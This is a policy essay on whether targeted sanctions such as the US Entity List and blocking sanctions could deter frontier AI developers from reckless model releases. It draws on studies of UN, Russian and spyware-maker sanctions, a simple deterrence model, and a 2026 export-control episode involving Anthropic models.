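# Can Targeted Sanctions Deter Dangerous AI Development?

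## How targeted sanctions work and how they might deter an AI developer

Targeted sanctions are restrictions that a government places on a named firm or person rather than a whole country. Some freeze assets or stop a person from travelling. Others, known as trade blacklists, cut a company off from goods and technology. *Crime and Sanctions* (Moiseienko, 2024) traces targeted sanctions to the 1990s, after embargoes on entire states had hurt civilians while the governments were shielded or even profited. The early targets were members of hostile governments and armed groups. Governments later sanctioned drug traffickers, corrupt officials and hackers, and the main US trade blacklist now includes makers of spyware, surveillance cameras and AI models.

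It is less clear whether such measures could keep an AI company from reckless work. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. For these companies, dangerous development means training or releasing a model without the safeguards that its known or likely dangerous abilities require. An example would be releasing a model that can help design a biological weapon, with nothing to stop a stranger from using it for that. The threat of sanctions would deter a company from such development only if it had a lot to lose, expected to lose it by being reckless, and expected to keep it by being careful.

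### The American instruments

The Entity List, kept by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has affected AI firms more often than any other instrument. Without a licence, nobody may send a listed party the goods, software or technology that its entry covers, usually everything subject to US export rules. Under BIS regulations, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who is listed. BIS's published criteria require only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has engaged in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The criteria give examples ranging from supporting terrorism to obstructing an inspection, but other conduct can also qualify. A notice in the Federal Register (2008)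 made explicit that the conduct need not involve American goods.

A listing restricts some dealings with a company but, oddly, not others. In CPJ's *‘A high-profile action’*, a 2021 interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists, the export lawyer Douglas Jacobson explains that an American furniture maker would need a licence to ship an office chair to a listed spyware company. Officials would review the application under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse it unless there was a strong reason to agree. Yet American companies could still buy from the listed firm. They could also sell it pure services such as web hosting, which fell outside the export rules, and a German supplier whose goods were not subject to US rules could carry on as before. The listing also did not cover affiliates that Commerce had not named. A later rule would extend listings to majority-owned companies,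 but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

Blocking sanctions, which the Treasury administers, are much harsher. They freeze the target's property under US jurisdiction and bar US persons from dealing with the target, which stops payments and services as well as goods. The government usually imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, an executive order describes the sanctionable conduct, and the Treasury names the parties who fit that description. The evidence can be thin here too. Moiseienko cites "credible evidence" as the American standard for targeted sanctions over corruption and human rights abuse, which is well below what a criminal or civil court would require, and courts review the decision only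 after it is made. Blocking automatically extends to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The government can also add secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties abroad who do business with the target.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* distinguishes two narrower lists that apply to Chinese firms. The Treasury's list restricts access to US capital markets for companies in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. The Defense Department's list, known as the Section 1260H list, covers firms that it finds to be "Chinese military companies", and triggers limits on government procurement that begin to take effect in 2026 and 2027. The secretary of state can also bar individuals from entering the US if there is reasonable ground to believe that their entry would have serious adverse foreign policy consequences.

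The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on asset freezes and travel bans. The EU decides on behalf of its 27 member states. British ministers impose sanctions on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a standard that Moiseienko also places far below the ordinary standards of proof. The EU and the UK both have programmes that sanction conduct such as human rights abuse anywhere in the world.

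The Entity List, the best-tested US blacklist, can be used only against foreign developers because its criteria rule out listing any US person. Several of the leading frontier AI developers are American, so the US government would need a different tool to restrain them.

### What a developer has to lose

A sanction can deter a firm when the sanctioning state can withhold something the firm needs. For a frontier AI developer, the obvious example is computing power. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14.

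A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them from a cloud provider, possibly in a third country, and for years this was the largest gap in the Entity List. Commerce moved to narrow it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under US arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the controls on physical shipments. The text of the rule also lists impeding the training of advanced models as an aim, according to Johnson's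 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The new rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards faces the same licence requirement as one with none. The threat of listing can deter a firm only through losses beyond the restrictions that every Chinese firm already bears, so each country-wide control weakens that threat a little. Easing those controls strengthens it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Critics saw this as a concession, but it also gave unlisted Chinese developers something to lose, since a listing with a presumption of denial would override the gentler policy for the listed firm.

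Sanctions can cut off a developer's chips more easily than its capital or customers. An Entity List entry may make investors and customers nervous, but it does not forbid anyone to invest in the firm or buy from it. Blocking sanctions forbid US persons to do either. According to Just Security, the label "Chinese military company" is likely to put off some investors, universities and business partners in other countries as well, even when the law does not require them to stay away. Visa bans and asset freezes can also target individual executives or engineers, who may care about them more than their employer does.

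The effect of sanctions also depends on how the developer distributes its models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Users need no account with the developer and pay it nothing, so cutting the firm off from customers after publication does not affect copies already in circulation. A sanction has to work before the release, which makes this the case where deterrence would matter most. US export rules provide no fallback if deterrence fails. The November rule deleted the special export category for model weights that a January 2025 rule had created, and that category had never covered published weights.

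### Deterrence and its neighbours

A government may put a firm on a sanctions list to change the firm's conduct (coercion), to limit what the firm can do whatever its intentions (constraint), or to show a wider audience what the government will not accept (signalling). *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023), a study of sanctions on organised crime based on more than 60 interviews, defines these three aims in much the same way. It distinguishes a fourth, "shaping", which means changing the incentives of parties who are not on the list. This is deterrence, or discouraging a party from doing something through the prospect of a penalty. Official language often blurs deterrence with coercion. For example, the US Treasury's 2021 sanctions review, as Moiseienko summarises it, treats deterrence and behaviour change as a single objective.

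The difference matters in practice because measures that serve one aim can undercut another. Sanctions meant to constrain a firm work best when they are imposed early and at full strength, before the firm has stockpiled chips. But a firm already under full sanctions has no further loss to fear, and so no reason to behave. Coercion calls for removing a firm from the list quickly once it reforms, but very quick removal makes others less afraid of being listed.

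Moiseienko raises a problem with the view that sanctions exist only to change the target's behaviour. Taken strictly, this view implies that governments should spare the most stubborn wrongdoers, since they are the least likely to change. Making an example of one offender to deter others is an old justification for punishment, but the European Commission says that EU sanctions are not punitive. Moiseienko is writing about corruption and human rights abuse, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A government that sanctioned one reckless developer mainly to deter others would be punishing it on evidence that a criminal court would not accept.

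### Why certainty tends to matter more than severity

If listing works as a punishment, research on punishment should be relevant. Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a moderate penalty makes a stronger impression on people when it is certain than a terrible one they hope to escape. Later evidence mostly supports him. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, especially the certainty of getting caught, and much weaker evidence that longer sentences do.

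Harsher penalties may add little deterrence for several reasons. People discount the distant future, so the tenth year of a sentence weighs less with them than the first. Most know little about maximum penalties and more about whether others escaped punishment. Officials also hesitate to use very harsh penalties, so raising the severity can lower the certainty. This last reason applies well to sanctions. Full blocking sanctions on one of China's leading AI laboratories would invite retaliation, most likely through controls on critical minerals if it were serious, according to Just Security. A developer that expects officials to hesitate for this reason will take the threat less seriously.

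It is uncertain how far the finding applies to companies, because the evidence comes largely from street crime. A firm with lawyers and a finance department may weigh a large, unlikely loss more calmly than a burglar does. Still, the severity of a penalty is limited for firms too, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer can gain G by being reckless, perhaps by releasing a model months before its safeguards are ready. Let p_r be its chance of being listed if it is reckless and p_c its chance of being listed if it is careful. L is the full loss from a listing, and e is the share of that loss which the firm can evade, for instance through front companies, rented computing abroad or a move to a friendlier country. Recklessness then brings G minus an expected loss of p_r × (1 − e) × L. Care brings no gain, and still an expected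 loss of p_c × (1 − e) × L. Comparing the two, the firm refrains if

(p_r − p_c) × (1 − e) × L > G

The left-hand side is the expected cost of recklessness. The figures below are illustrative, with G fixed at $2 billion and L at $10 billion.

| Situation | p_r | p_c | e | Expected cost | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reckless firms risk listing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $2.5bn | refrains |
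| Careful firms risk it nearly as much | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.5bn | goes ahead |
| The firm can evade most of the loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | $1bn | goes ahead |

Even in the favourable first row, deterrence fails once a careful firm's chance of being listed reaches 0.1, or once the firm can evade 60 percent of the loss. Harsher penalties are a poor way to restore it. In the second row, the government would have to raise L above $40 billion, and if p_r and p_c were equal, no penalty would deter the firm, however large.

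Several features of the Entity List raise p_c, a term that gets less attention than it deserves. A low standard of evidence makes it easier to list innocent firms as well as reckless ones. BIS's criteria also allow it to list a firm over circumstances outside the firm's control, such as a host government that keeps blocking inspections. A firm that expects to be listed anyway, because of its nationality or its government customers, will see little point in restraint.

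Among other simplifications, the model treats the firm as risk-neutral and its choice as a single event. The probabilities are the firm's own beliefs, which may be wrong. G is the least reliable number. A developer convinced that the first company to reach some level of AI will dominate its industry may put G so high that no realistic sanction could match it.

A firm already on the list faces a different sum. The listing has happened, and what it can still win is removal. It complies if

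(r_c − r_n) × (1 − e) × L > G

where r_c and r_n are its chances of removal if it complies and if it does not, L is now the loss that still lies ahead, and G is what it gives up by complying. With the same illustrative figures and half of the loss evaded, compliance has to raise the chance of removal by more than 40 percentage points. If the firm has learned to evade 80 percent, removal is worth only $2 billion to it, and even a guaranteed removal would merely match G. Delay therefore works against the government: the longer a firm stays on the list, the more workarounds it finds and the less removal is worth.

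The procedure also makes removal difficult. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. If each of the four permanent departments had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a removal, independently of the others, all four would agree about 41 percent of the time. A department that disagrees with the result can take the matter to higher bodies and eventually to the president, but the firm has no further appeal within the export-control system. In deciding on removal, the committee considers whether the firm has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or no longer poses a significant risk. In November 2025, for example, BIS (2025) removed one Chinese entity from the list after reviewing additional information and concluding that it posed no significant risk.

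### The grounds for listing AI developers so far

The wording of the Entity List criteria would allow the committee to list a foreign developer for training a dangerous model without safeguards. The committee would have to judge this contrary to US national security, which it could reasonably do. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have listed an AI developer specifically for unsafe development.

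BIS has given other reasons for listing AI companies. It listed the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. In December 2022 it added 36 entities, many of them companies that develop, make or sell AI chips, and it listed most of the 36 for acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support the same modernisation, according to *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*. The head of BIS also mentioned human rights abuses, the ground on which it had listed several surveillance firms in 2019. This record gives a Chinese laboratory reason to avoid ties to the army and the police, but no sign that testing its models more carefully would make a listing less likely.

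The closest thing to a sanction for unsafe development was an order against an American company, rather than a sanctions listing. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department restricted them after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered all foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, including some of Anthropic's own employees. According to a summary of Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump’s Ban of Anthropic’s New AI Models* (2026), the company said it had to switch the models off for everyone to comply.

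Officials described the export controls in terms similar to those of a targeted sanction against dangerous AI development. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix the flaw, which he accused it of refusing to do. Anthropic answered that the flaw was minor and that other models had similar ones (ANI, 2026, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access was due to begin returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's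 return*).

This was coercion, and it looks strong on the part of the model that concerns removing sanctions, because officials said publicly what they wanted fixed and the restriction ended in under three weeks. Its value as a deterrent to other developers is more doubtful and depends on the point the two sides disputed. If Sacks was right, a rival could learn that refusing to fix a known flaw leads to a shutdown. But if Anthropic was right and comparable flaws in other companies' models led to no order, a rival would have had trouble telling which conduct to avoid.

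## What studies of past targeted sanctions found

No government appears to have put an AI developer on a sanctions list for unsafe work, so evidence about the likely effects has to come from other targets. Researchers have studied warlords, autocrats, Russian companies, and the law firms and accountants whose job includes turning sanctioned people away. Nearly all of this work starts from sanctions that a government imposed. People who were deterred changed their behavior and avoided sanctions, which makes them much harder to count.

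### The record of UN sanctions

The most thorough study of targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and policy practitioners. Its database covers all 23 UN country programmes of targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which hosted the project. The researchers split these programmes into 63 episodes, with a new episode usually beginning when the Security Council changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions. A programme can start as an arms embargo meant to stop a war and become, years later, a travel ban on people who threaten the peace agreement, so a single rating for the whole programme would make little sense.

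Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), researchers gave each episode two scores for each aim (coercion, constraint and signalling). The first rated the outcome from 1 to 5. For coercion, 1 meant that the target ignored the Security Council and 5 that it met all the principal demands. The second rated how much the sanctions had contributed to the outcome, from 0 to 5. Researchers called sanctions effective only if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, so they did not count it as a success for sanctions when a target gave in mainly because of military force.

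*How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that on this test UN sanctions succeeded in coercing a target 10 percent of the time, and in constraining or signalling 27 percent of the time. The gap is partly due to different scoring standards. Constraint could earn a 4 if the target faced higher costs and made minor changes of strategy, whereas coercion required the target to meet most of the demands.

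The numbers also depend heavily on judgement. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), a preliminary report on 56 episodes, gave success rates of 13 percent for coercion, 42 percent for constraint and 43 percent for signalling. The seven episodes added later can hardly explain why the rates then fell. Even if constraint had failed in all seven, its rate would have dropped only to about 37 percent, so the researchers probably regraded some of the earlier episodes as well. They acknowledged that the hardest part was isolating the effect of sanctions, because the UN had combined them with other measures in every episode.

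None of the three rates measures deterrence. Signalling comes closest, but a high score meant that the UN had stated a norm clearly and the target had suffered stigma, not that anyone else had decided against breaking the norm. The targets were governments, rebel movements and terrorist groups, many of them fighting for power or survival. A company deciding whether to delay a product usually has less at stake, so 10 percent would be a poor forecast of how often a sanctioned AI developer would change course.

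### When sanctions tend to work

Biersteker, who directed the consortium, and van Bergeijk think the average success rate matters less than the conditions that affect it. The first condition they discuss is the target's trade with the sanctioning country. When that trade had been worth more than 10 percent of the target's GDP, sanctions succeeded almost half the time, compared with a third of the time overall. These figures come from a database of all kinds of economic sanctions, including embargoes on whole countries. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent is its dependence on chips that the sanctioning government controls, and that dependence may be far above 10 percent.

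Successful sanctions also tended to work early. About 40 percent of successes came in the first year, while about 60 percent of failures lasted more than three years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute this to workers and capital moving into activities that the sanctions do not affect. The easiest targets may also give in early, so that the later years contain mostly stubborn ones. The pattern is therefore consistent with a given firm becoming harder to influence over time, but does not prove it.

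The remaining conditions concern the target's politics, the coalition behind the sanctions and the demand itself:

- Sanctions did better against more democratic governments, and worse against ideologues or leaders who feared for their lives if they complied.
- They did better when many countries took part, because the target then had fewer places to turn.
- Narrow demands, such as holding an election or handing over suspects, worked better than general ones such as improving human rights.
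- In the UN data a single type of sanction never worked alone. Effective episodes combined three or four on average.

The finding about democracy applies only to governments, since companies have no electorate. The finding about ideology may apply to companies too, since a founder who sees building superhuman AI as a historic mission could be as hard to move as a revolutionary. The finding about narrow demands applies easily to companies. A firm can comply with an order to withhold a model's weights until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards hold, and a government can check that it did. An order to develop AI responsibly would be harder to follow or check because it doesn't specify what the firm must do.

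### Threats and the missing successes

Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that expects them and knows how much they will hurt should give way beforehand if giving way would hurt less. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions mostly on targets that doubted the threat or had already decided to accept the harm. A target that has decided to accept the harm is unlikely to change its mind once sanctions begin.

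Studies of imposed sanctions thus leave out many of the successes. Suppose 100 developers are tempted to release a dangerous model. If the threat of listing stops 60 of them, and the government lists the other 40 and 4 of those reform, the policy has changed the conduct of 64 developers. If the threat stops nobody, and the government lists all 100 and 10 reform, the policy has changed the conduct of only 10. The measured success rate is 10 percent in both cases, because it counts only the developers who were listed.

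So a low success rate understates the deterrent effect of sanctions, but the rate doesn't show by how much. The number of deterred targets might be large or close to zero. Biersteker and van Bergeijk believe that sanctions over nuclear weapons have discouraged other countries from starting similar programmes. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

Better measurements exist of how traders respond to the threat of sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the countries sanctioning it threatened further measures unless the war ended. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that trade with Russia in goods that were later restricted fell many months before the restrictions took effect. A wide range of trade that no government ever restricted also fell. Importers and exporters reacted to the threat, but the Russian government, whose conduct it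 was supposed to change, continued the war. Investors and chip suppliers might similarly back away from an AI developer once officials started talking about adding it to a sanctions list. Being suspected of recklessness would then do a developer more harm, which helps deterrence only if the suspicion usually falls on the right firm.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk also write that sanctions are most effective when they are unexpected, which is a drawback of threatening them first. A target with warning finds new partners and stockpiles supplies, and an AI developer might stockpile chips.

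From 1989 to 2015, governments rarely gave in to explicit Western threats of sanctions over democracy or human rights. This is probably because autocrats who allow a fair election may lose power, which is worse for them than most sanctions.

Sanctions imposed on these grounds seem to have done harm. The UN, the US or the EU began such sanctions 86 times between 1990 and 2021, using a mixture of targeted and broader measures. A statistical study matched 60 of these cases with unsanctioned countries that had the same history of sanctions over the previous four years. It gave the most weight to countries that also had similar records of coups and disputed elections, protests and civil conflicts, and were similarly close to the West politically. It then compared how the two groups changed.

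In the year sanctions began, the sanctioned countries scored about 0.06 lower on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy than expected from the comparison countries, and a year later they scored 0.08 lower. A gap of 0.06 is about how far Britain scored below Norway in 2022. Human rights also appeared to worsen, but that estimate is less reliable because the two groups were already on different trends before the sanctions. Results did not visibly improve after the shift towards targeted measures began in about 2005.

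The true harm may be smaller, because matching cannot remove every difference between a country in crisis and the countries it is compared with. Even after matching, the sanctioned group had slightly more coups and disputed elections. Sanctions imposed for other reasons, such as drug trafficking or weapons proliferation, showed no strong effect on democracy or human rights. This suggests the harm comes from something specific to sanctions imposed over democracy, perhaps rulers cracking down on opponents whom the sanctions had encouraged.

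A company has no political opponents to jail, so this particular harm does not carry over, but the autocrat's reasoning might. If the demand is to stop training frontier models altogether, a developer may think complying would end its business, and the threatened listing would have to be worse than that to change its decision. The developer could comply with a demand to test a model for two more months and stay in business.

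### What sanctions cost Russian companies

The best evidence on companies comes from the American and European sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries around the world. They then compared how each firm's results changed after the sanctions with how results changed at unsanctioned peers in the same country and industry. This helped separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the price of oil, Russia's main export, which collapsed at about the same time.

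Compared with their peers, sanctioned or associated companies lost on average about a quarter of their operating revenue, over half of their asset value and about a third of their employees. The sanctions did not legally apply to subsidiaries in which a sanctioned firm held only a minority stake, but these suffered about as much as majority-owned ones. Business partners seem to have avoided both kinds without checking the ownership percentages closely.

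Firms that the Russian government had designated as strategic before 2014 largely escaped these losses. Ahn and Ludema explain this with a model in which sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from some foreign inputs, and the government then decides what to pay for the firm's output. If the government cares little about that output, the firm absorbs the loss and may close. If the government would rather nationalise the firm than lose it, the government takes the profits and bears the losses, so the sanctions barely affect the firm. In a 2019 version of the paper, Ahn and Ludema report that this shielding added substantially to the total cost of the sanctions, and that firms lost more in industries that depended on Western services.

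Other researchers have found milder effects. Settles, Gaur and Väätänen compared 180 sanctioned Russian firms with more than 36,000 unsanctioned ones from 2011 to 2020 and found no long-term damage, according to the University of Florida (2023). *Bypassing Sanctions* (Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Keerati found sanctioned firms shrank less than comparable ones because they took up so much of the country's domestic credit. The samples may explain some of the disagreement. Settles and his co-authors used publicly traded companies and had data up to 2020, whereas Ahn and Ludema included private firms and were writing in 2017, when a recovery would have had little time to show. A firm that expects its losses to fade after a few years has less reason to fear sanctions.

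This matters for AI because the developers that foreign governments would most want to restrain are often the ones their own governments most want to keep. In the illustrative model of a firm's choice, a state that covered half of the firm's remaining loss would cut the expected cost of recklessness from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion, well below the $2 billion gain. But a government can give a developer cash more easily than advanced chips that no domestic factory makes. Shielding a firm also gives the government a reason to restrain it, if the government believes restraint would end the sanctions.

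### Whether the gatekeepers comply

Governments rely on private firms to carry out financial sanctions. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) tested whether firms do so. They sent more than 10,000 emails to law firms, accountants and incorporation services around the world, asking for a shell company or a corporate bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials whom the United States had sanctioned under the Magnitsky Act of 2012, with only the middle initial changed. A simple web search would have revealed the link to a sanctioned official. The other emails appeared to come from ordinary customers in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

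The researchers ran the experiment in countries with and without Magnitsky-style sanctions laws, once before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and again in May 2022. The table gives the share of emails that got no answer and the share that led to an offer of service without adequate proof of identity.

| Countries and period | No reply, sanctioned names | No reply, ordinary names | Offer without proof of identity, sanctioned names | Offer without proof of identity, ordinary names |
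|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the law, 2019–20 | 78% | 76% | 4% | 4% |
| With the law, May 2022 | 84% | 68% | 3% | 7% |
| Without the law, 2019–20 | 64% | 63% | 10% | 7% |
| Without the law, May 2022 | 77% | 63% | 5% | 7% |

Before the invasion, a name on the sanctions list made almost no difference to how firms responded, even where the law forbade the business. Afterwards many firms stopped answering the sanctioned names, although the law had not changed. Findley and colleagues conclude that the war mattered most and that the law strengthened its effect. The reply rates seem to give little support to the second part of that conclusion, because the gap in non-response between sanctioned and ordinary names grew by about 14 percentage points in countries with the law and 13 in countries without it. All the sanctioned names were Russian and none of the ordinary ones were, so some firms in 2022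 may have been avoiding Russians rather than sanctioned people.

Sanctions never completely cut off access to anonymous shell companies. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* reports an estimate that a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 enquiries to obtain one in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022. Email enquiries are free, so sending more of them is an inconvenience at most.

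For an AI developer, the gatekeepers would be chip distributors and cloud companies. They too might pay little attention to an obscure listing and much more to one that followed a widely reported AI disaster. The penalty would then be least certain before a disaster, when deterrence is most useful. However, a developer would find sanctions harder to evade than a sanctioned official does, because the official needs only one careless lawyer, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a place to run them.

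Langenmayr and colleagues used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements to compare deposits in tax havens from sanctioned and unsanctioned countries between 1996 and 2015. After the United States sanctioned individuals, haven deposits from their country rose by about 18 percent. When the US and the EU both listed individuals, deposits in Switzerland fell sharply instead, although the estimate for all the havens together was not statistically significant. Broader financial sanctions on a country's economy reduced haven deposits by around 30 percent.

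The deposit figures are by country, not by person, so the extra money may belong to people on the list or to others who feared being added. The second possibility is more worrying for deterrence, because it would mean that people had responded to a visible threat by preparing for sanctions without changing what they did. In the few cases that Langenmayr and colleagues could trace in the leaked Panama Papers, most people had set up an offshore structure years before being listed. This fits with early preparation for sanctions, but they may have done it to avoid tax.

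### Whether listed people change their conduct

Sanctions can hurt people without changing their minds. *The Design and Impacts of Individual Sanctions* (Portela and Van Laer, 2022) reports interviews with six people from Côte d'Ivoire and five from Zimbabwe who had been on UN, EU or US sanctions lists. Travel bans and asset freezes had disrupted their work, and several described serious hardship. One could not receive his salary, and another said his children had missed school. Yet none had changed their political views because of the sanctions, except to trust Western countries and international bodies less.

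Some of the sanctioned people Portela and Van Laer interviewed had grown closer to others on the list. The EU's list for Zimbabwe reached 203 people at its peak, enough that being on it became something like a sign of membership rather than a stigma. One former minister said he would have felt overlooked if the EU had left him out. Others had learned of their listing from a newspaper, or did not know about it until the interview. Several did not know why they were on the list or how to get off it. Most said they could not have changed government policy anyway, though Portela and Van Laer acknowledge that people who agree to such interviews may be those with little power or a grievance to air.

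The tendency of ruling party members to stay loyal under pressure matters mostly when sanctions target governments. The communication failures would be just as damaging with AI researchers, since people cannot avoid a penalty for conduct they do not know is forbidden. Researchers may also have more to lose than a provincial politician. In the interviews, people whose work involved the sanctioning countries were among those who suffered most, and many AI careers depend on American employers, conferences and cloud services. But a junior engineer, like a deputy minister, may have no say over the decision that the sanctioning government wants to change.

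American sanctions on the International Criminal Court offer a closer parallel, because they punish professionals for decisions made at work. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, two deputy prosecutors and eight judges, mainly over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and an earlier decision to allow an investigation that could cover US forces in Afghanistan. The sanctions disrupted judges' banking and use of American online services, but the court's rulings did not visibly change. In July 2025, a month after the first four judges were sanctioned, the court refused to withdraw the warrants. In December its appeals judges rejected another Israeli challenge, and within days the United States sanctioned two judges from the majority.

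The effect of an earlier round of sanctions is less clear. The first Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's previous prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, in 2020, and President Biden lifted the measures in April 2021. That September her successor, Karim Khan, set aside the inquiry into US forces to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. The sanctions had already ended, but he may still have taken them into account. Judges rule in public and their reputations depend on resisting pressure, so they are among the least likely people to give way openly. Prosecutors can more easily avoid sanctions unnoticed when deciding which cases to open, as can AI researchers when choosing between job offers.

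## Spyware makers: NSO Group and Intellexa

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers. Sanctions on its makers are one of the closest precedents for sanctions on a reckless AI developer, because spyware makers also depend on scarce technical talent, build a product that is dangerous in the wrong hands, and say that the customer is responsible for any misuse. The best-known maker is NSO Group of Israel, whose main product, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the user clicking on anything. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. It later froze the assets of people and companies behind Predator, a rival product from a network called Intellexa.

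### What the listing cost NSO

The Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru, a smaller Israeli spyware maker, to the Entity List in November 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) states that both had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. The department penalised the companies for developing a dangerous product and selling it to governments that abused it, and did not accuse either of misusing American goods. This is about as close as the Entity List has come to punishing reckless development. Both listings carried a presumption of denial.

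NSO had relied on products and services from Amazon, Dell, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, according to a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Outsiders can't easily tell how much losing these suppliers hurt the company. American companies could still sell NSO web hosting, and ordinary computers are easy to buy through a reseller.

The financial damage is clearer. About a week after the listing, traders quoted an NSO loan of over $300 million at 70 cents on the dollar, a record low, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The company's incoming chief executive had just resigned. Later that month Moody's cut NSO's credit rating by two levels and predicted slower sales because of the restrictions, as Globes reported in *Moody's* (2021). NSO owed about $500 million at the time and had been worth $1 billion two years earlier. It later defaulted on the debt and laid off about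 100 employees, and in 2023 creditors foreclosed on its parent company, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. The American defence contractor L3Harris looked into buying NSO's technology in 2022 but gave up after the White House objected.

Some of this might have happened without the listing. In June 2021, five months before it, NSO had only $29 million of free cash, even after borrowing everything available on its $30 million credit line. Its profits had fallen the year before. Moody's had already cut its rating once, from B2 to B3, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Moody's downgrades NSO to B3 with negative outlook*.

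Israel's defence ministry licenses spyware exports, and in the month of the US listing it reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37. That cut would have reduced NSO's sales on its own. But Israel may have acted partly because of the listing, in which case the listing also affected NSO through Israel's export policy.

NSO survived, but it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to court filings reported by CTech, an Israeli technology news site. CTech also reported that evidence at a later trial showed NSO had a 140-person research team with a $50 million budget. If those figures describe roughly the same period, NSO was still taking in at least $38 million a year and could pay for most of its research from sales.

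### Separating the listing from the WhatsApp lawsuit

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using its systems to infect about 1,400 phones. The lawsuit makes the effect of the listing harder to measure. On 8 November 2021, days after the listing, a US appeals court rejected NSO's claim that it was immune from the suit, so the fall in the price of NSO's loans that week may reflect both the ruling and the listing.

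The listing probably did more than the lawsuit to turn NSO's shortage of cash into a default. The layoffs and the foreclosure came before December 2024, when Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable. Until then the lawsuit had brought NSO legal fees and bad publicity but no damages.

In 2025 the lawsuit became the greater threat. A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*. In October Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (2025). The final judgment was $4,447,190, ten times the compensation, according to Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

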